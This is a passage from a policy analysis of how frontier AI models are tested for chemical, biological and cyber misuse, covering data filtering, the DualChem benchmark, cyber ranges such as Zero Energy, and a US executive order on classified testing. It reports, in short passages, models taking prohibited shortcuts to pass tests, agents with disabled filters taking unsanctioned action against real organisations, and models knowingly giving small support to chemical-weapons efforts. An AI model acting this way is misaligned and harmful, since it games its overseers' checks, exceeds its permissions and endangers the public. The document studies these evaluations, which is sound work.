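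Other proposals place the controls elsewhere or justify them differently. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers for the AI tools, with checks on who is using them. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues for managed access to US data partly to make the data more useful, since they now sit in separate, incompatible collections that researchers struggle to combine.

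The main scientific objection is that a model's quality is limited by its data. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) warns that restricting large amounts of data would probably hinder research, and calls it impractical. The objection is weaker if only 1% of data is restricted, provided that share doesn't grow. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the harder case of an outbreak, when early data on the new pathogen are both the most useful to vaccine researchers and among the most likely to fall into a restricted tier. An emergency exemption would release the data quickly, but nobody could take them back afterwards.

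There is also a political objection to filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that the same techniques can remove historical events from a model's training data. Anyone who manipulates a public dataset can also influence the models other developers train on it, without those developers noticing.

Tiered access to biology data would leave fewer people able to mark a test on the restricted data, although a biologist could apply for access, which is much easier than getting a nuclear weapons clearance. But new measurements that had never circulated would make a good answer key, because no model could have memorised them.

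### Facts a model could work out

Even perfect filtering only prevents a model from recalling what it would have read. Let r be the share of test questions whose answers the model has read and remembers, and let s be the chance that it works out any other answer from general knowledge. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

score with the text = r + (1 − r)s

score without the text = s

and the filter lowers the score by r(1 − s). If r is 60%, a better reasoner loses much less:

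| Chance of working out an unread answer (s) | Score with the text | Score without it | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 10% | 54 points |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on the harder version of the test, so s must have been close to zero for those questions. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and *Deep Ignorance* describes them as weaker than other open models of similar size. Current frontier models reason far better, so the experiment provides very little evidence of what s would be for them.

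Some evidence on withholding training data comes from models trained on proteins instead of English. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They then tested how well each model ranked mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For the filtered models, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (with a 95% range of 13% to 60%). That gain must have come from the proteins of other organisms, including some close relatives of viral proteins that this version of the filter left in.

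In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, perhaps because all proteins obey much the same physics. Most of the harm was in one family of viruses, and two others showed almost none. These differences would have been hard to guess from a list of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues could find them only because they had laboratory measurements to check the predictions against.

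It is also unclear how many neighbouring subjects a filter would have to cover. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares removing only biology from Wikipedia with removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. A wide filter leaves the model less to reason from, but it also removes knowledge that doctors and students need. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap heavily, whatever the method.

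In a secret field, governments have in effect already filtered the training data. Apart from leaks, the text never reached the public web, so r is close to zero. Secrecy also prevents a model from looking up the text online, which filtering doesn't. This supports part of Khlaaf's objection to testing models for nuclear secrets, since a model is unlikely to recite what it never read. But with r at zero, the whole score is s, and only someone who already has the answers can estimate s.

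Outsiders could get a rough idea of how well a model can derive secrets by withholding an open subject from its training and testing how much of it the model can reconstruct. Roland and colleagues withheld public nuclear physics papers, but they measured how well their models predicted text, not whether they could derive a missing result. Even the full test would not show whether weapon secrets are as easy to derive as ordinary physics.

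## Chemistry, where basic science is public and few human trials exist

Textbooks, journals, patents and safety databases already contain most of chemistry, so models don't need to work it out for themselves and evaluators find it fairly easy to write tests. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes how a chemist who had just finished a PhD had a new research group write and review questions every day, partly as a team-building activity. Eight academic chemists checked 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026), which tests explanations of molecules and reactions. *LabOPBench* (2026) tests practical judgement in the laboratory, and five undergraduates and five doctoral students answered 100 of its organic synthesis questions as a human comparison.

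Models learn about hazardous substances from this literature too. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* measured how well twelve models with public weights could predict the structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. All twelve predicted the toxic ones better, perhaps because people write more about them. But the hazard label used to sort the compounds also covers many ordinary industrial chemicals, and knowing a compound's structure is far from enough to make it. Concern about public toxicity data led Campbell, Herington and White (2023) to examine ways of censoring it in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*.

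Other parts of the field are restricted. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals and their ingredients in three public schedules and limits what its members may do with them. Export controls require licences for some chemicals and equipment, and sometimes for technical know-how. These rules mainly restrict materials, but governments also keep some records of weapons programmes secret, and companies guard the details of industrial production.

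Chemistry therefore falls between biology and nuclear weapons. As in biology, graders are easy to find and instruments can check harmless work. But some of the people who know why real weapons worked or failed are not free to discuss it, which is also true of nuclear weapons.

Scale matters more in chemistry than in biology. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI evaluation, points out that chemicals don't multiply after release, so the harm is limited by how much someone makes. Large-scale production is a separate skill, and the public literature on it is probably thin. Even for small-scale work, *Safe(r) self driving labs* notes that published data may not prepare a model for impure ingredients, differences between equipment or poorly documented conditions.

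Many public tests don't cover these practical questions. *SciHazard* (2026) notes that earlier safety tests used lists of regulated substances or prompts meant to get past safeguards, and mostly tested factual recall. In the essay, the chemist doubts that questions about, say, 500 dangerous chemicals are enough, because knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to fix a failed reaction. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post, proposes asking models to spot warning signs in material from documented public cases. That would provide ground truth without requiring secret information, but it would measure how much a model helps investigators rather than attackers.

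### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry questions that could serve either research or harm. Scale built it under a research agreement with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to start with.

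*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them. Government specialists advised on the scope of the test and the types of question. Advising is a useful role for people who may know restricted facts, because they can point to the subjects that matter without writing down the reasons.

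Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model's help and 48% with it.

### From accuracy to uplift

A model that scores 67% can correctly answer many questions about chemistry that someone could misuse. The score also measures how useful the model is to an honest chemist, because Scale chose questions whose answers could serve either purpose. It has no baseline, so it can't show how much a person would gain from using the model.

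The human result is closer to a measurement of uplift, which FedScoop explains as help beyond a person's existing knowledge. But how to interpret the result depends on what the unassisted participants were allowed to use, which Sehwag's announcement doesn't specify. If they had to work from memory, a search engine could also have provided some of the 16-point gain. The announcement also omits the number of participants, so readers can't judge how precise the figures are.

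People with a model did about as well as the average model alone. They may have just copied the answers of the model they had. Any who had one of the best models did worse than it would have done alone, as often happened in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues. The chemistry graduates' scores rose by more than the 12 percentage points in that study, but by a smaller factor, 1.5 compared with about 3.5, because they started much higher.

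A real project would need many correct answers in a row. Suppose each answer is right with probability a, independently of the others, and one wrong answer ends the attempt. The chance of getting n answers right is then aⁿ. DualChem's human scores would give:

| Correct answers needed | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 16 points | 1.5 |
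| 3 | 3.3% | 11% | 7.8 points | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.2 points | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.06 points | 58 |

The same gain on single questions can thus imply a tiny difference in success rates or a very large ratio between them, depending on the length of the task. Neither assumption is realistic. Someone who gets one step right is more likely to get the next one right, and people can often tell when a reaction has failed and try again. DualChem's questions also don't follow a single project from start to finish, and its scores don't cover getting the materials or doing the work.

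Amazon's trial of attack plans, by contrast, found no material uplift for chemical weapons, as one would expect if the open literature already provides most of the help. DualChem may have found a gain because its baseline was weaker, or because exam questions require precise answers while a plan can stay vague.

### Models that flag a question and answer it

The models often flagged a question as dual-use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases, which Sehwag told FedScoop was the most surprising result. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, and a model that refused everything it flagged would refuse a lot of ordinary chemistry, so the result does not necessarily show that safeguards failed.

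More worryingly, Sehwag expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of severity also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings, so training a model to act on its own ratings might make it refuse many of the wrong questions. It is hard to judge how poor the models' ratings are, though, because the experts were also guessing what a stranger might do with an answer, and Sehwag's announcement gives no figure for how well they agreed with each other.

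In February 2026 Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models operating a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts toward chemical weapons. This is evidence about what the models would do, not about how useful their help was.

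### Why Scale keeps the questions private

DualChem is a held-out test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale made sure no model had seen the questions before. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a harmless chemistry test that lacks this protection. It has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents, and OpenAI could not rule out that its models had already seen the material, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) reports.

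On that test, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the points, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra earned 95.4% for assembling molecular structures but only about half the points for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. The models may have already seen the papers containing the answers, which makes high scores harder to trust and low scores more convincing as evidence of weakness.

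Outsiders can't inspect DualChem's questions, but this matters less than it would in the nuclear field because a university chemistry department could write a similar test and see whether it gets similar results. The questions also may not stay secret forever, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, though not the answers.

### What developers publish about chemical risk

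Anthropic's thresholds (CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones) cover both chemical and biological weapons, but its published evidence is overwhelmingly about biology. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which prioritized biological risks, Anthropic wrote that it relied on partners for chemical weapons assessments. The card's section on chemical risk is two sentences long and gives no results from those assessments.

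The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is similar. Anthropic did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons, but the card describes five automated biology evaluations and gives their results. It also includes an organic chemistry test, but in its coverage of the model's general scientific abilities.

Anthropic can reasonably argue for less chemical testing at CB-1, because it already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the matching safeguards, so more tests might not change any decision. That argument doesn't work for CB-2, because Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold. The two automated tests for CB-2 concerned RNA sequences and the outer shells of harmless viruses, and Anthropic also considered a protein-design exercise. None of these would show whether a model was unusually good at designing small molecules.

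In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reaches a single conclusion about chemical and biological risk. In the summary, the company says it is releasing Fable with the same biological safeguards as before, and names biology and cybersecurity as examples of the dual-use fields in which it restricts the model. For Opus 5, it said it blocks high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate use and monitors for chemical risks. Questions like DualChem's have legitimate uses, so they would presumably pass the block, and any misuse would have to be caught through monitoring.

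Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists chemical and biological threats separately in the company's compliance framework, but its safety policy puts them under one heading, as do OpenAI's and Meta's risk categories. A joint category makes it easy to treat evidence about biological threats as if it also covered chemical ones. Amazon scored chemical plans separately in its trial and has published more on chemistry than Anthropic has.

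### The missing laboratory trial

The human results from DualChem and Amazon both come from written work. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people carry out chemistry in a laboratory with and without a model, as Active Site did for biology.

The priority given to biology is the best documented of the possible reasons, since Anthropic states it outright. A commenter on the chemist's essay gives the usual justification, that a pathogen could cause a pandemic and a chemical weapon could not. The chemist accepts the difference in scale but argues that chemistry still needs its own tests. Chemical attacks may also be easier to carry out, since chemical plots in the historical records Amazon used reached delivery about twice as often as biological ones. Putting biology first therefore makes most sense when the main concern is the worst cases, as it is in the companies' frameworks.

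A shortage of specialists is less well documented. The essay raises the concern that biologists design most "chem-bio" tests and miss problems specific to chemistry, but it gives no count. Scale and the academic groups found enough chemists to write and check hundreds of questions, so any shortage is of chemists who work on AI safety, and funding could probably fix that.

The danger to participants is a plausible reason, though none of these developers gives it. *Safe(r) self driving labs* warns that gaps between published data and real conditions can lead to runaway reactions or toxic by-products. A beginner following a model's mistaken advice could get hurt even when making something harmless. Universities manage this risk in teaching laboratories, so safe tasks exist. But a supervisor who steps in to prevent an accident also helps the participant, and in the Los Alamos biology pilot such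 help made it harder to tell how much the model had helped.

Cost must also help explain why chemistry has few human trials, since even biology has only one large laboratory trial. Secrecy explains little of the shortage, because a trial with a harmless product needs no restricted facts. Secrecy would matter more afterwards, when someone had to decide whether success with that product predicted success with a weapon. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it assessed whether Opus 4.5 could help state biological weapons programmes. It blamed "information access restrictions" for part of its limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which capabilities would matter to them.

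## Cyber, where a computer can check the result

In chemistry and biology, evaluators have to assume that success with a harmless substance predicts success with a weapon. Cyber evaluators can mostly avoid this problem by copying the real target. A web browser on an isolated computer is the same program that people run at home, and a model can break into it there without harming anyone.

The field is also fairly open. Companies and independent researchers publish many of the flaws they find, usually after a fix is available, and players in hacking competitions often post their solutions. Defenders rely on this literature, and models and control groups can learn from it too. The main secrets are undisclosed flaws and the defences of particular networks.

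Marking is easier still, because a program can do it. An evaluator hides a string of characters, called a flag, where a model can reach it only by breaking in, and the program checks whether the model has returned the right string. Nobody needs to judge or even understand the method. Most of the difficulty with novelty also disappears, because an evaluator can test a new attack by running it on a copy of the target program.

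### Competition-style puzzles

The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, has made its cyber tests progressively harder since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then used puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and later built simulated attacks, according to an account reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty.

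Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In later results reported by Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, well ahead of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). The tasks still distinguished the two leaders from the other two models, but there were fewer than 100 of them, so the gap of under three points between the leaders could easily be chance.

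The institute also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

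Such estimates become unreliable when models succeed too often. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the institute limited how much text a model could process and generate on each task. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high to calculate a reliable time horizon. If a model solves every task, an evaluator can conclude only that its horizon is longer than the longest task.

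Models also became too good for two of OpenAI's cyber tests to be informative. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired both tests, its own set of puzzles and a public test of known software flaws. It had used them to decide whether models reached "High", the second-highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests require a model to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. It awards partial credit for 16 intermediate results that a program can verify. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

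OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because the flaws were public and Astra could have read about them in training. In one task, the model failed to use the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%.

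noze treats the drop from 100% to 39% as a measure of how far the first test had lost its value. Memory probably explains part of it, but the recent flaws may also be harder, and the scoring rule matters. The older test combines five attempts at each flaw. If a model has a 39% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in five) = 1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%

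Two tests could differ by 50 points only because one counts single attempts. The comparison between models is more reliable because neither is likely to have had much exposure to information about the recent flaws. Astra still scored more than three times as high as Sol.

SRE-Bench avoids contamination by using 19 privately written programs, which its makers compiled into 262 versions. Models have to work out how each program behaves without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, so it has skills that don't depend on having seen the answers. But keeping a test private doesn't stop it from becoming too easy. SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, and it was already almost useless for measuring the next model.

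Evaluators can go further and use flaws that the public doesn't know about. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, 21 of the 22 challenges depend on such flaws. The company also tested Astra in a laboratory on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra found new flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to successfully attack the official version. Automatic marking would have accepted the first success as valid, so specialists still had to check that the test was the right one.

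Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on real systems, but none at the highest level of difficulty. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have every available protection in place.

| Test | What the model works on | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
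|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | older published flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, new version | flaws published June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | privately written programs | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | mostly undisclosed flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | long attack tasks | 27% | 59% |

Irregular ran the last two tests and OpenAI ran the others. The scoring rules differ, so scores can't be compared across rows, but Astra is ahead in every row.

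OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have got different results on well-protected targets because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. They may also have chosen different targets. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products while their makers worked on repairs. This kind of secrecy can end fairly soon because software flaws can be repaired, unlike the physics of a nuclear weapon. Publishing the details of a flaw does little harm once the maker has repaired it and most users have updated.

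### Simulated networks

A real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many computers, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack alone. The Last Ones, the first range that the institute reported a model completing, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

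In results the AI Security Institute published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between it and the earlier version about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, were stronger evidence of progress, because the newer version completed it three times and no model had done so before.

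Both ranges were small, had no defenders, and contained a route that the designers had planted. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. It has no planted route, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers missed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, so its staff may know restricted facts, as may the government specialists who advised on DualChem.

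On 1 December, the AI Security Institute announced that two models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run the first time the institute used it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

| Results published | Model | Range | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
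| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so its failures don't prove that it lacked the ability.

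Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78% on this network, by the usual statistical standard. Repeating the test shows how consistent a model is, but the institute can't tell from one network how the model would do against a different company.

Pass rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but speed and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to solve the range, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

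### What the networks leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so nobody would lock a model out, however conspicuous its activity. This is a common weakness in this kind of test. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) notes that earlier tests seldom checked whether a model could keep going under defensive pressure, and that many used small networks with a fixed route through them.

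Small risks add up over a long attack, as they did over a chain of chemistry answers. If defenders stop an attacker with probability d at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − d)ⁿ

For an attack of 32 steps, like The Last Ones, a model that would otherwise always succeed finishes 72% of the time if d is 1%, 19% if d is 5%, and 3% if d is 10%. Fairly modest defences could therefore make a reliable attacker fail most of the time. But even if d is 10%, someone who tried 100 similar companies would still expect about three successes, and at $168 per attempt would spend less than $17,000 in total. Real defenders also don't have an equal chance of stopping an attack at every step. On Irregular's set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in finding and using flaws but only 52% in evading detection. This suggests that defenders would make a difference,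 though capable models might soon learn to avoid them.

The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which removed some ways to break in but left the models with less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, though they had no login details. Thesis9 says the institute compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold. Despite these advantages, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can do more than this range required.

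The institute kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the risk of allowing access. In July 2026, the institute detected that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were disabled. A sealed range is much safer, but a model in one can't look things up or download tools as a real attacker would.

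### When the marking program is wrong

A model can reach the flag without using the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one of the institute's studies sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited. Some of this may still be relevant to misuse, since a real attacker wouldn't follow the intended route either. But a shortcut that exists only because of how the evaluator set up the test raises the score without showing that the model could attack anything else.

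Evaluators have added further checks. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges on known flaws, generates a new flag for each run and uses a second AI model to confirm that the attack relied on the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to noze. OpenAI added an AI reviewer to another test, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the test's public marking program often couldn't identify exactly which flaw an attack had used. These reviewers bring back some of the judgement that automatic marking was supposed to remove. But they can rerun the attack with the intended flaw repaired, a kind of check that nobody can run on a written plan for a weapon. If the attack still works, the model must have used something else.

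### Flaws and defences that stay secret

Undisclosed software flaws make it harder to establish what attackers can already do without AI, but they have less effect on grading the AI's work. An evaluator can confirm that a newly discovered flaw is exploitable without knowing whether anyone else has found it. But intelligence agencies and criminal groups keep flaws to themselves, so a discovery that looks like a major advance to outsiders might add nothing to what a well-equipped government already has. It would still matter a lot to smaller groups, which have no stockpile of secret flaws.

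The defences of classified networks are harder to test models against because only the networks' owners could build a faithful copy. A result on Zero Energy therefore gives little idea of how a model would do against a military system. A government can run such a test in secret, and US Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified cyber test. Private companies' defences are often confidential too, but a company can hire an evaluator and show it the network. A bank, for example, can have its software tested this way without releasing customer records.

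### Measured capability and real damage

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can either find and use new flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's November decision to give both GPT-6.2 models the same rating. The institute said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models.

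These definitions concern what a model can do, not how much it adds to what a person could already do. The institute didn't compare people with and without a model on Zero Energy, and it has published no estimate of how long the range would take a human attacker. Some reports contrasted the model's five hours with the five months people spent building the range, but Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks. For a beginner, nearly all of the model's success would count as uplift, because the beginner could do almost nothing alone. An expert team might have succeeded without the model, so the model would mainly save it time and money.

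The results also don't apply directly to the public product. The institute tested the models without their cyber safeguards, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits and checks users who want fewer restrictions. Such measures don't work for models with public weights. In July the AI Security Institute found that these models were closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they had been 6 to 10 months behind. It said this finding could not be used to predict whether they would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

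Actual damage is much harder to measure than capability. The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. That rise came before any model had completed The Last Ones, so autonomous attacks of the kind the ranges test are very unlikely to explain it. Weaker models could still have helped with smaller tasks, such as writing fraudulent emails. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* counts more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The two counts cover different sets of incidents, so they don't show a trend.

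To attribute damage to AI, investigators would have to find out who was behind an attack, whether they had used a model, and whether they would have succeeded without it. Attackers have strong reasons to hide their identity and their use of a model, and there is no control group to show whether the attack would have succeeded without one. Victims may also keep quiet to protect their reputation.

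## Executive Order 14409 and the classified cyber test

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to build a classified cyber test for AI models. The test's tasks and pass mark are secret, and officials decide who sees the results. Cybersecurity itself is still a fairly open field, and many outside groups can test how well a model breaks into computers, because they only need a copy of the target and a program that checks the result. Nuclear specialists would break the law if they published the answer key to their tests, but no such law covers cyber skills in general, so the government must have other reasons for keeping its test secret.

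### What the order says

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so it knows a lot about both attack and defence.

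The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order says the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

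The order's 30-day window ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though some press accounts describe it as a window before public release. Trusted partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could have it more than 30 days before public release.

The role of the NSA's director is less clear than most summaries suggest. Under the order, the director makes "such a determination", but the preceding sentence covers both setting the threshold and sharing assessments. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) took this to mean that the director decides when to share results. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*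 (2026) states that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold, because that is the only thing the earlier sentence tells anyone to "determine". In that case, the order doesn't specify who applies the threshold, though the NSA seems the most likely candidate.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. It sets up no classified test for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although outsiders are far less able to test for nuclear risks than for cyber ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. Models would escape review if their developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. The report also warns that federal systems would become a target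 if they held sensitive details about models.

### The halt on CAISI's reports

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) already tested models for cyber risks. On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The reported reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order was giving CAISI's work to a new group.

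Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked both officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help researchers and companies. The only CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models he wanted American businesses to avoid.

CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page on the NIST website, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the reported instruction. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack The Last Ones, compared with step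 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

These results are hard to reconcile with the reported reason for the halt. Readers of the assessment learned that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Moonshot was due to release the weights four days later, after which anyone could run the model without supervision. An attacker would probably learn more from that report than from one about an American model that people can use only through its developer's filters. CAISI may have judged that warning defenders mattered more, but that reasoning would also apply to American models. The officials'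 instruction isn't public, so its exact scope is unknown.

In August a House Democrat wrote to the Commerce Secretary about another gap. Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI to study both in its AI Action Plan. Khanna asked for the specific reasons for the halt on model reports and set a deadline of 1 September.

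### A framework that only companies could read

An official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) said the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

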